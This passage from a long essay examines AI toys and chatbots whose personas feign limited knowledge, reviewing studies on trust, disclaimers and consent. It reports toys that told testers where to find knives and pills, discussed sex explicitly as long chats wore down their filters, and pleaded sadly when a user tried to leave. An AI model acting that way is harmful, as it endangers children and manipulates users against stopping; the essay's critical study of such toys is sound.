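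These experiments make errors easy to notice. In a version that The Psychologist describes, one robot got the names of a hairbrush and a teddy bear wrong, a mistake that any child who owns either would spot. But a child who asks a talking toy bear how many legs a spider has usually doesn't know, so the child learns nothing about the toy's reliability when it answers "six". In *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025), pupils used a child-friendly chatbot that answered questions about astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes, and some tested it with questions they could already answer. The pupils still generally trusted its answers and called it "smart".

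A five-year-old will probably learn to distrust the bear if its charming mistakes are about colours or the days of the week, but will probably believe what it says about camels and spiders. Children may also accept an error they have noticed. 2SER's *Children have more faith in robot’s intelligence than their own* describes a study led by Anna-Lisa Vollmer in which children often gave in to pressure from robots that were clearly wrong.

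### A machine that says it is a child

The bear is a talking machine that claims to be four, which gives a child two conflicting clues about how much it knows. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, compared these clues, but each came from a different speaker. They asked 143 children aged four to six whether they would rather put science questions to a voice assistant such as Alexa or to "a child just like you". Each child then heard an explanation from both. The children preferred to ask the voice assistant, and most also endorsed its explanation at first.

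In half of the sessions the voice assistant gave the poor explanation, which just repeated the question in other words. The choice of explanation made no significant difference to the children's first endorsements. They seem to have judged the speaker more than the content, which is worrying if children give a toy the same authority they give to other machines. In a second experiment, with 167 participants, children also preferred the assistant to a teacher.

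But the answers are hard to interpret, because the experimenter asked whether the child liked what the assistant or the other child had said, and a child can like an explanation without believing it. More importantly, none of the children heard a voice assistant that claimed to be a child. The result suggests that young children find a speaker less credible for being a child and somewhat more credible for being a machine, but it doesn't show which effect would be stronger for a talking plush toy that presents itself as a child.

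A toy's claims about its inner life may also affect how much people discount what it says. *The Minds That Matter* describes experiments with robots that had a "mind", a "heart" or a "body". All three did better than a comparison robot as sources of knowledge and as social partners. A bear that tells a child it has a heart may therefore seem better informed, which would make the child less likely to discount what it says.

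Children can also doubt the character without doubting its claims. In interviews for *Lilo* (2026), a practice chat program with AI characters who pose as other children, some participants began to doubt that a character was a real child when it didn't remark on a grown-up word like "empathetic". A child who doubts the bear in this way may decide that it is really a clever computer and trust its facts more. *Lilo* also cites research in which a chatbot that reacted inappropriately lost users' trust even when its information was accurate. A child might distrust a giggling warning about poison for the same reason, which supports having the bear drop the baby voice before it talks about the pills.

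### The experiment that is missing

The experiments most relevant to personas measure different outcomes, and those with the most childlike cues tend to have the weakest measures of belief.

| Experiment | Who took part | Childlike or modest cue | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | Adults | The label "toddler" | Liking and intended use |
| Zhang and Liu | University students | A cute avatar or a baby face | Impressions and predicted choices |
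| *Personalized to Persuade* | Adults | None; a warm manner | Trust and reliance |
| Yazan and colleagues | Adults | None; a warm manner | Agreement with a stated fact, which is close to belief |
| Salem and Sumi | Pupils aged 14 and 15 | An anime face with an adult voice | Whether false statements deceived them |
| Haber and colleagues | Children aged 4 to 6 | A real child as the rival speaker | Whom to ask and whose explanation they preferred |
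| Li and colleagues | Children and adults | None; past errors | Whom to ask and whom to believe |

No published experiment appears to test whether adults discount a factual claim because a childlike chatbot makes it, but one would not be hard to run. Participants would estimate the chance that a claim such as "camels store water in their humps" is true, hear a chatbot state or deny it, and then estimate again. Paying them for accurate estimates would give them a reason to report what they believe.

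The same model would supply the answers in every group, half of them true and half false. In one group it would speak like a toddler and say it is four, and in another it would speak plainly and say nothing about itself. Two more groups would separate the stated age from the manner of speaking. In one, the chatbot would speak plainly but say it is four, and in the other it would speak like a toddler but never mention its age. If only the toddler speech reduced belief, then the stated age, on which the lowering view rests, would have no effect.

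Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they took each answer as a joke. People will ignore "six" whether they think the bear is playing or ignorant, but only those who think it is playing have recognised the claim as performative. Asking for the estimates again a week later, without the chatbot, would show whether people remember the claim after they have forgotten who made it. To detect a fall in agreement from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group if each person judged one claim, and fewer if each judged several.

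The true claims matter as much as the false ones. If listeners doubted the toddler's true answers as much as its false ones, the persona would have protected them from mistakes but also deprived them of good information. The researchers could weigh the benefit against the loss by checking which listeners' final estimates were closer to the truth. In a version for young children, they would have to use only harmless falsehoods, like the one about penguins in Suriname, and correct them before the children went home.

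## Whether disclaimers and fiction labels change what people believe

If a childlike voice doesn't reliably make listeners cautious, a toy company could print a fiction label on the box, such as "Teddy makes things up", or show a disclaimer in an app, such as "Teddy can make mistakes". Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, already shows a similar notice. A plain notice would help the lowering view, because an adult would be unlikely to mistake it for part of the act. But people can read, understand and believe a label and still pick up a false belief from the toy, such as that a spider has six legs.

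### False facts in stories

People pick up information from stories, including false information. Marsh, Meade and Roediger found in 2003 that readers relied on fiction for information even when the stories contradicted fairly well-known facts. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, looked for a way to prevent this. They gave students stories with factual errors and later tested their general knowledge.

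In Marsh and Fazio's first experiment, warning students about the errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. In the second, every student received a warning, and some read versions simple enough for eleven-year-olds. The simpler text should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes, but it didn't help. In the third, readers looked for errors after every sentence and learned fewer of them. They still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments. A child playing with a toy bear is unlikely to check every sentence.

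Stories can also change opinions. Green and Brock (2000) had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the closer their beliefs came to those the story implied, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

Absorption might also make false facts harder to notice, since it may keep readers from using what they already know. But *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* raises the possibility that readers who are following a plot take in fewer side details, including false ones. In that case, a child might remember little of a remark about spiders made during a pirate game, but remember the same remark if it came up in a game about counting legs.

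It's reasonable to learn geography from a novel, since most novelists put invented people in a world with real oceans. A reader who sees the word "fiction" therefore knows that some of the sentences are untrue, but not which ones. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone remembering a live role-playing game in which the king's assassination was pretend but the player really did hide in a forest.

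Gander and colleagues think that people usually keep fact and fiction apart in memory, though they cite readers of a story who came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. They propose that people separate the two by reasoning about the content, by remembering where the information came from, or by storing a link between the memory and the idea of fiction. A child can test the bear's claim about treasure under the sofa by looking. But the claim that spiders have six legs sounds plausible, so the child has to remember that it came from the bear and that the bear was playing at the time. Experiments they review found that memories of fact and fiction are similar in clarity and detail, so the child's memory of the spider claim may feel no different from a memory of something a teacher said.

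### The sleeper effect

A label can work when people read it and stop working later. Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubtful source becomes more persuasive over time. Researchers first described it after showing a propaganda film to American soldiers during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. In later experiments, people could still remember the untrustworthy source when asked, but seemed to have stopped connecting it with the message.

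Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets on messages that came with a reason for doubt, usually a source with little credibility and sometimes a disclaimer. The first follow-up came an average of 18 days after the message. The table gives the change in agreement as *d*, which is the change divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small.

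| What people received | Average change in agreement over time (*d*) |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to accept it | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, the doubtful messages did not become more persuasive over time, since the views of people who had read nothing shifted by the same amount. But the credible messages lost influence while the doubtful ones kept theirs, so the source mattered less as time passed. Immediately after reading a doubtful message, people already agreed with it more than those who had received no message, despite the reason for doubt.

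Agreement rose by an average of 0.25 when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had heard the message repeatedly, knew the subject well or had a stake in it. The rise tended to be larger when the reason for doubt had worked well at first. In one experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín describe, people read about a new car and then saw a disclaimer. Those asked to imagine driving the car came to favour it more over time (0.59). The others seemed to favour it less (−0.26), though that could be chance.

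A game with a toy bear shares some of these conditions, because the child takes an active part and may hear the same lines many times. It would therefore be safer for the bear to say "let's pretend" before a game than "only joking!" after it. This stretches the evidence a long way, though, because nearly nine in ten of the data sets came from university students, most of whom read arguments, and the single word "six" contains no argument to remember.

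### Telling people that an AI wrote it

The label that lawmakers most often propose for AI text identifies the author but not whether the text is true. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some saw no label. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

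The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply missed or rejected it. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Older people were a partial exception, as their support rose about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

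This label called the AI an expert, so readers may have taken it as a recommendation as much as a warning. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, reports mixed results. Teigen and colleagues found that people were significantly less persuaded by arguments labeled as AI-written than by the same arguments labeled as human-written. In an experiment by Böhm and colleagues, people thought the author less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

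Lowering belief helps only when the statements are false. The Debrief describes an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If that result holds for toys, an AI label could make the bear's warning about grandma's pills less credible and its claim about spiders more credible.

### Warnings that a video is fake

A warning that a specific item is false gives people more information than its author's name does. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, in which an invented local official appeared to admit taking a bribe.

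In the second experiment, some participants first read a general warning that deepfake videos exist, while others read that this video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

| What participants saw | Judged the official guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% |
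| Confession covered by noise | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the video's effect, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Only part of the remaining effect came from people who didn't believe the warnings. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

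There may be a less worrying explanation. The official did not exist, so participants may have taken the confession as the experimenters' way of telling them how the story went. They could then have judged the official guilty within the story, as viewers do with a murderer in a film they know is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. If this is right, many participants had formed no false belief about the real world.

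The warnings also reduced belief in a genuine recording. When participants watched an unedited video of an actor playing the official, 89.7% judged him guilty because of it. This fell to 65.8% when the researchers wrongly told participants that the video was a deepfake. The general warning lowered guilt ratings for both real and fake videos, without making people more likely to think the video they saw was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. "Teddy makes things up" is a general warning because it applies to the bear's true statements as well as its false ones.

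Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In a deepfake video, a woman accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning again reduced but did not eliminate the video's influence. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions.

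Pairing an untrustworthy witness with a warning resembles giving a toy both a childish persona and a fiction label. The persona gives people a reason to doubt the speaker, and the label gives them a reason to doubt the content. The two reasons for doubt overlapped, so the warning lowered guilt ratings much more when the witness was a doctor than when she was a fraudster. Even with a warning, the fraudster kept about half of the influence that the doctor had without one. It is also hard to predict what will make a speaker less credible. In the first experiment, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues expected British participants to doubt the witness more if she had an Indian accent, but the participants believed her slightly more.

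### Notices that cover every answer

Most chatbots carry a standing notice, which stays the same whatever the chatbot writes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the one ChatGPT uses, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They also used a real subject, which avoids the problem of the invented official. In the first experiment, they divided 603 Americans into six groups. Most of the groups read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group saw the notice straight after the article. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how far they agreed with claims like those in the article.

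The notice had no detectable effect on their agreement or on their general trust in AI. The data on agreement were almost six times more likely if the notice had no effect than if it had one. Another group first read a longer passage explaining how AI systems pick up biases and make things up. They trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them just as much. Distrusting a source evidently does not give people the knowledge to find its mistakes.

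In the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers tested a 77-word correction after the article, which said that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by a *d* of 0.36. Among participants who had also read the passage about AI's failings beforehand, the researchers detected no remaining influence. The advantage of correcting over warning is less certain than this suggests, because people who read only the correction did not differ significantly from those who read only the passage.

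Standing notices may do so little partly because users already know that AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that most survey respondents knew this. They disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice to check the results. That preference is only weak evidence that such advice would lead them to check, and checking has its own limits. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of those who trusted the chatbot most checked its answer by asking the same chatbot. Consulting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate, which the researchers attribute partly to the chatbot's answer having already shaped their thinking.

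A general notice also doesn't show how often a particular system is wrong. The notice is the same whether the system tends to admit that it doesn't know an answer or to guess.

Suppose two toy bears each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and any guesses they make on the other 40 are wrong. If the first bear guesses on 2 of those 40, 3% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second guesses on 24, 29% of its answers are wrong. The notice "Teddy can make mistakes" would be equally true of both, but a parent would want to treat them very differently. The parent would learn more from an error rate on the box, provided the company measured it with the bear in character.

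### Doubt about a single answer

A system can also express doubt about one answer at a time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how often people relied on an AI's answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people judged each opening. With so few people, the order of the middle two may be due to chance, but the difference between the first and the last is far too large for that. It is also far larger than any effect of a standing notice, although the comparison is not quite fair, because participants here had little except the wording to go on, while readers of the economics article had a page of arguments.

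In a more realistic task, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an invented AI search engine. When the engine's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. This suggests that doubt expressed by the bear itself would influence users more than the company's small print.

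A hedge on one answer is more useful than a standing notice because it can help users tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose the bear answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users could learn at most from a standing notice that each answer has an 80% chance of being right. But if the bear says "I'm not sure" before 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, then 70 of the 75 answers it gives plainly are right, or 93%, compared with 10 of the 25 it hedges, or 40%. Users can then rely on the plain answers and check the hedged ones.

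A limited-competence persona loses this advantage. If the bear says "I think, but I'm only little" before all 100 answers, users will again trust every answer equally. To keep the advantage, the company would have to let the bear sound confident when the model has good reason to be ("Eight! I know that one!") and hesitant only when it does not. This also requires a model that can tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

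Showing where an answer comes from can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers watched people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases a participant answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong, and in 7 of those the participant had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a sum about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. But participants had to ask for sources, and at first they rarely did. A plush toy cannot easily show a source, though it can suggest looking in a book together.

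### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some notices concern what the speaker is rather than whether its statements are true. New York and California, for example, have asked companies to remind people who use chatbots for companionship that they are not talking to a human (WUWM, 2026). In February 2026 the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such rules in an opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*.

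Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders will protect people who knowingly choose to talk to a chatbot, since they already know it isn't a person. They also think that reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they worry most about people who are already isolated. The Independent explains that somebody who turns to a chatbot in distress may feel worse when reminded that their confidant is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not reject all reminders, but want researchers to find out how to phrase them, when to send them and when to pause them.

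The first half of their argument fits the results of Gallegos and colleagues, in which the vast majority of participants believed the AI label and were persuaded anyway. The second half is plausible but needs a direct test. Researchers could randomly assign companion users to receive regular reminders or none, then compare the two groups' loneliness and distress over several months.

The argument also applies only to people who know they are talking to a machine. It is no reason to withhold the truth from a five-year-old who thinks the bear is alive, or from a man who believes a chatbot is a woman waiting for him in New York. A company could drop the reminders that arrive every few hours and still have its bear answer truthfully when someone asks, "Are you real?"

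### How long a correction lasts

Most experiments on AI labels measured belief within minutes, so they are a poor guide to a toy that a child may own for years. A permanent notice could easily become less effective over time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a notice telling users to verify each piece of advice, says the effect may not last in long-term use. As one remedy, it suggests showing the notice only where errors are especially common, which would make it more like a hedge.

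Corrections of particular claims appear to last longer. *Debriefing works* followed up about 1,500 people who had read fake news stories in an experiment and then learned in a debriefing that the stories were false. Their average rating of the stories' truth fell from 28.9 before the debriefing to 20.6 at the follow-up (*d* = 0.31). They also rated the fake stories they had seen before as less true than new ones. If they had remembered the stories but forgotten the correction, one would expect them to rate the familiar stories as more true.

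The sleeper effect may have been absent because the debriefing addressed the claims themselves. People who are told that a claim is false don't need to remember who made it, as they would if they were told only that its source was doubtful. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues add that some corrections fail because removing false information leaves a gap in people's understanding, and people may go back to the false information if they have nothing else to fill the gap.

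If an AI bear has said during a game that spiders have six legs, it could easily finish with "Spiders really have eight, you know", which gives the child something true to remember. This would not spoil every game, because the bear only has to correct false statements that a child might believe outside the game. It would not have to correct a pretend claim that there is treasure under the sofa.

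## Whether users can consent to a less truthful system

If people accept the risk a warning describes, the warning can change what a company owes them even if it doesn't change what they believe. The audience at a magic show, for example, pays to be deceived about which hand holds a coin. The argument from consent extends this reasoning to personas, so an adult who buys a toy bear knowing that it gets things wrong on purpose has no complaint when it says that a spider has six legs.

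This argument is consistent with the bear lying, unlike the theories of assertion behind the lowering view. It requires only that the buyer has waived the right to complain, much as a boxer waives the right not to be hit. It also respects adults' choices, since a ban on such bears would deprive them of a harmless pleasure they had chosen.

### Agreeing in advance to be fooled

The philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* (1978) mostly argues against deception. Her definition of a lie, as given in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, is close to the traditional one. She gives every lie an initial negative weight, so lying needs a justification that telling the truth does not. She also asks liars to consider how the lie looks to the person deceived.

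Consent matters because it can change how the deceived person views the lie. Bok accepts some deceptive practices, such as using unmarked police cars to catch speeding drivers, if the public can debate them openly and agree to them beforehand. Drivers can't tell which cars belong to the police, but they know such cars exist and can campaign to get rid of them.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can consent to a lie. A buyer who knows that "six" is false isn't deceived by it, and one who doesn't know has apparently not agreed to that falsehood. The police cars suggest that people can agree to a policy instead of to each statement. Volunteers in a placebo trial do this when they accept that they may get an inactive pill without being told. Wendler and Miller (2004) proposed a similar approach for psychology experiments, called "authorized deception". Researchers would warn volunteers that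 some of what they hear about the study will be inaccurate, let them decide whether to take part, and explain the deception afterwards.

Acceptance of risk may be an even better model. By playing, footballers accept some chance of a broken leg without consenting to one, but they don't accept the chance that an opponent will bring a knife. On this model, a buyer can accept the risk of being wrong about spiders without accepting every risk the bear creates.

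Either way, valid consent normally requires relevant information, enough understanding to use it, a free choice and the power to withdraw.

### What a buyer would need to know

To consent to the bear's mistakes, an adult would need to know that the bear makes them deliberately, which subjects they cover, whether it will give a straight answer on request, and how to turn the mistakes off. The bear explains none of this by saying "I'm only four", and if it is only pretending to be limited, it also misdescribes the product.

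Philosophers have examined how deception undermines consent mostly in discussions of sex, where the stakes are far higher than in buying a toy. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty argues that it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex, whatever the deception is about, even if it concerns one's attitude to pets. His argument centers on deal-breakers, facts that would have led the person to refuse had they known them. For a parent buying an AI toy bear, the deal-breaker might be that it guesses about medicines.

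In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty's verdict but think the explanation conflates two requirements, one on what the person asking for consent discloses and one on what the person giving it understands. If any mistake about a deal-breaker made consent invalid, a buyer who misread an accurate description on the bear's box would not have validly consented, and no company could be sure its customers had. If the problem is deceptive disclosure, the company is at fault when it describes the bear inaccurately, but not when a buyer misreads an accurate description. A company that advertises "a four-year-old friend who is still learning" without mentioning the capable model or the instruction to make mistakes has therefore disclosed too little, even to its most careful customers.

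Ordinary people use the word "consent" more loosely than philosophers do. Under the standard philosophical account, as Sommers describes it, consent has to be given knowingly because it expresses a person's autonomous will. But in the experiments in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), most participants thought that someone who agreed because of a lie had still consented, in cases ranging from surgery to contracts. A toy company therefore can't show much by asking customers whether they consented to the bear. Many would say yes even if the company had misled them, and might still think it had treated them badly.

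### Terms that hardly anyone opens

Even if the company explains everything in its terms of use, few buyers will probably read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. At that rate, 10 to 20 of every 10,000 people who bought the bear would open the terms, and fewer would read to the end.

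Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested understanding more directly in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by asking 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms giving up their first-born child as payment. The students may have trusted the university not to harm them, but customers trust shops in much the same way.

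In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) conclude from evidence of this kind that mandated disclosure, which requires companies, doctors and others to give people information before they make a decision, generally fails. In the 2011 version of the article, they trace its failures to the politics that produce the rules, the incentives of those who must disclose, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. They add that disclosure often hurts the people it is supposed to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

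Other scholars think this goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work, and Bubb's *TMI?* treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. The critics have a point about messages that are short and arrive when people need them, such as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window.

During set-up, the bear's company could ask, "Should Teddy sometimes get facts wrong for fun?" If the default were "no", changing it to "yes" would be decent evidence of consent, at least to wrong facts about animals. A sentence on page nine of the terms would provide very little evidence of consent. If the company claimed that it had told its customers, that would be hard to take seriously, since it can count how many of them opened the page.

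### Choosing freely and being able to stop

An adult who picks the bear from a shelf of ordinary bears chooses freely. But if a bank gives its only help line a persona called Pip, who is "new here and still learning", customers who need to close an account haven't chosen Pip. Being patient with a beginner doesn't mean they consent to wrong answers.

An adult can withdraw by taking out the batteries, but will still have any false beliefs the bear has already produced, and may not know which ones they are. Researchers deal with this by debriefing their volunteers, and a toy company could do the same by giving users a list of the untrue things its bear had said. The records needed for this may well exist. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toy company Curio keeps transcripts of children's conversations for 90 days and lets parents read them.

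A persona can also make it harder for users to stop using a system. Murray and colleagues at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four AI toys but could properly test only three. When a researcher told Miko 3, a small robot with a face on a screen, "I need to leave you now", it answered "Oh, no" and said how much it enjoyed being with the researcher. Asked how it would feel if the researcher went away, it said it would be very sad. When the researcher tried to leave on another occasion, it made a scared expression and put its hands to its face. Curio's rocket, Grok (unrelated to the chatbot of that name), sometimes wished the researcher a great time and sometimes proposed another game.

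These replies varied between conversations, and Murray and colleagues present them as a sample. An adult could laugh them off, but a lonely adult might not. The sad robot would then be using a false claim about its feelings to keep the user in the arrangement that permits false claims, which a magician doesn't do to an audience that wants to leave.

### Health, money and the limits of a game

Consenting to one kind of deception does not mean consenting to others. The audience at a magic show agrees to be fooled about coins and cards, but that does not permit the magician to lie when someone smells smoke and asks whether the theatre is on fire. Similarly, an adult who buys an AI bear that miscounts spiders' legs has not agreed to false answers about a grandmother's pills.

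A sincere question doesn't always withdraw consent to being lied to, so sincerity alone can't explain the fire case. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly play werewolves and the rest have to identify them. A villager who asks "are you a werewolf?" badly wants the truth in order to win, but has still agreed that the other player may lie. The fire case differs in where the answer will be used, because the person who smells smoke needs it to get out of the building.

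This gives a workable test for the bear. Consent to the game covers a false answer if the user would act on it only inside the game. Answers about health and money nearly always fail this test, because people take medicine and spend money in the real world. "How much treasure do we have?" is part of the pirate adventure, but "does this cost anything?" is usually about real money, even when a child asks Captain Bear. The question of cost comes up with real toys. After each exchange, Miko 3 suggested four things to say next, and Murray and colleagues found that the fourth sometimes opened content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, whether or not the family had one.

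An adult might also agree explicitly to false answers about health, for example by ticking a box that says "Teddy may lie to me about anything, including medicine." One could respect that choice as one respects a decision to climb without ropes, but a climber can see the drop, while someone who ticked the box months ago and now has a headache and a bottle of tablets may have forgotten it. The company could easily protect that person by asking again. False answers about medicine also aren't worth the risk, because a bear that is wrong about tablets isn't noticeably funnier than one that is wrong about spiders.

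Research ethics sets a similar limit. The American Psychological Association's code allows deception in some experiments but forbids researchers to deceive participants about a study that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

### Children, and the parents who agree for them

A five-year-old can agree to a pirate game and end it by shouting "stop", as children do with each other all the time. A toy bear that stopped when told would be respecting a real agreement. But the child can't agree to a policy under which a toy sometimes says false things in earnest, because they would have to understand what the toy is, who profits from it and what might follow. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports the concern that young children may struggle to tell AI from real people. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative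 Tendencies’* (2026), Michael Robb of the non-profit Common Sense Media mentions their "magical thinking". Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay told NPR in 2025, "It's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here."

Older children are harder to classify. According to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children were curious at first, then got annoyed when the toys failed to follow them. They eventually called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. These children plainly felt able to stop, but it is easier to lose patience with a toy that doesn't listen than to notice that a fluent toy has said something untrue.

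Companies sometimes rely on age limits to keep out users who can't consent, and the leading chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, based on Common Sense Media's survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, adds that most of the young users turned to chatbots for help with homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. A company that writes a persona for consenting adults should therefore expect some nine-year-olds to ask it sincere questions and use the answers in real life.

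Parents can consent to many things for a child, and they tell plenty of untruths themselves, such as those about Father Christmas. They choose these with a particular child in mind and can stop when the child starts to worry. To hand that discretion to a company that makes an AI toy, they would need accurate information about the toy and some control over it. Demand for AI toys is considerable. Education Week reports that in a survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, 15% had already bought one and 49% had bought or were considering one.

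Murray and colleagues found large gaps in both information and control:

- Miko's app told parents that the robot had been in use for 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used it for over an hour.
- The app's daily time limit, which required a subscription, did not apply to the robot's conversations at all.
- Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, gave parents no record of what it had said, and started talking without asking for a parent's consent.
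- Curio did better, with full transcripts that the researchers found reasonably accurate.

In a test very close to the pills example, Murray and colleagues also asked the toys about dangerous household objects. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3 often said that a grown-up could explain better. Curio's rocket tended to say that it wasn't sure and change the subject, which was probably a feigned limit. Most parents would consent to that pretence because it protects the child, but Miko's reply also protected the child and was closer to the truth.

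Safety filters also tended to weaken in long conversations. Kumma avoided most adult topics at first, but in exchanges of up to an hour it discussed sex in explicit detail. A parent who tries the bear for five minutes before giving it to a child is therefore basing their consent on its safest responses.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports mixed results from PIRG's tests of seven toys a year later. Kumma, which FoloToy had taken off sale for a time, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. But the GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, and the Alilo bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a rigorous review. Ropet, a robotic pet, photographed a researcher in a mode that its company said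 prevented new photographs. A parent who had agreed to the toy because of that mode would have relied on a false description of it.

These tests show that parents often lack the information they need to consent on a child's behalf. None of them counted ordinary factual errors, so they do not show how often a childlike toy is wrong about spiders. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three toys and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because of features that create emotional attachment. A defender of such toys could still argue that better products would make parental consent meaningful, and for play that seems right. But that consent would not cover jokes about pills, since a parent has no authority to accept a serious danger to a child for the sake of a joke.

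### Robot pets and people with dementia

Care homes give robotic animals to people with dementia, many of whom can no longer consent. The best-studied is PARO, a furry robotic baby seal that responds to touch and sound by moving and making noises. PARO doesn't talk, so it tells no lies in the strict sense, and its limits are real rather than feigned. The worry is that people will think it is alive.

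Robert Sparrow raised the classic objection in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). Sparrow argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, since the value of a pet's company depends on there being an animal that responds to them. Sparrow held that indulging in this delusion is sentimental and breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that companies therefore act unethically when they design robots to encourage it. In dementia care, the claim about companies matters most, because nobody would blame a confused resident for failing to see the world accurately.

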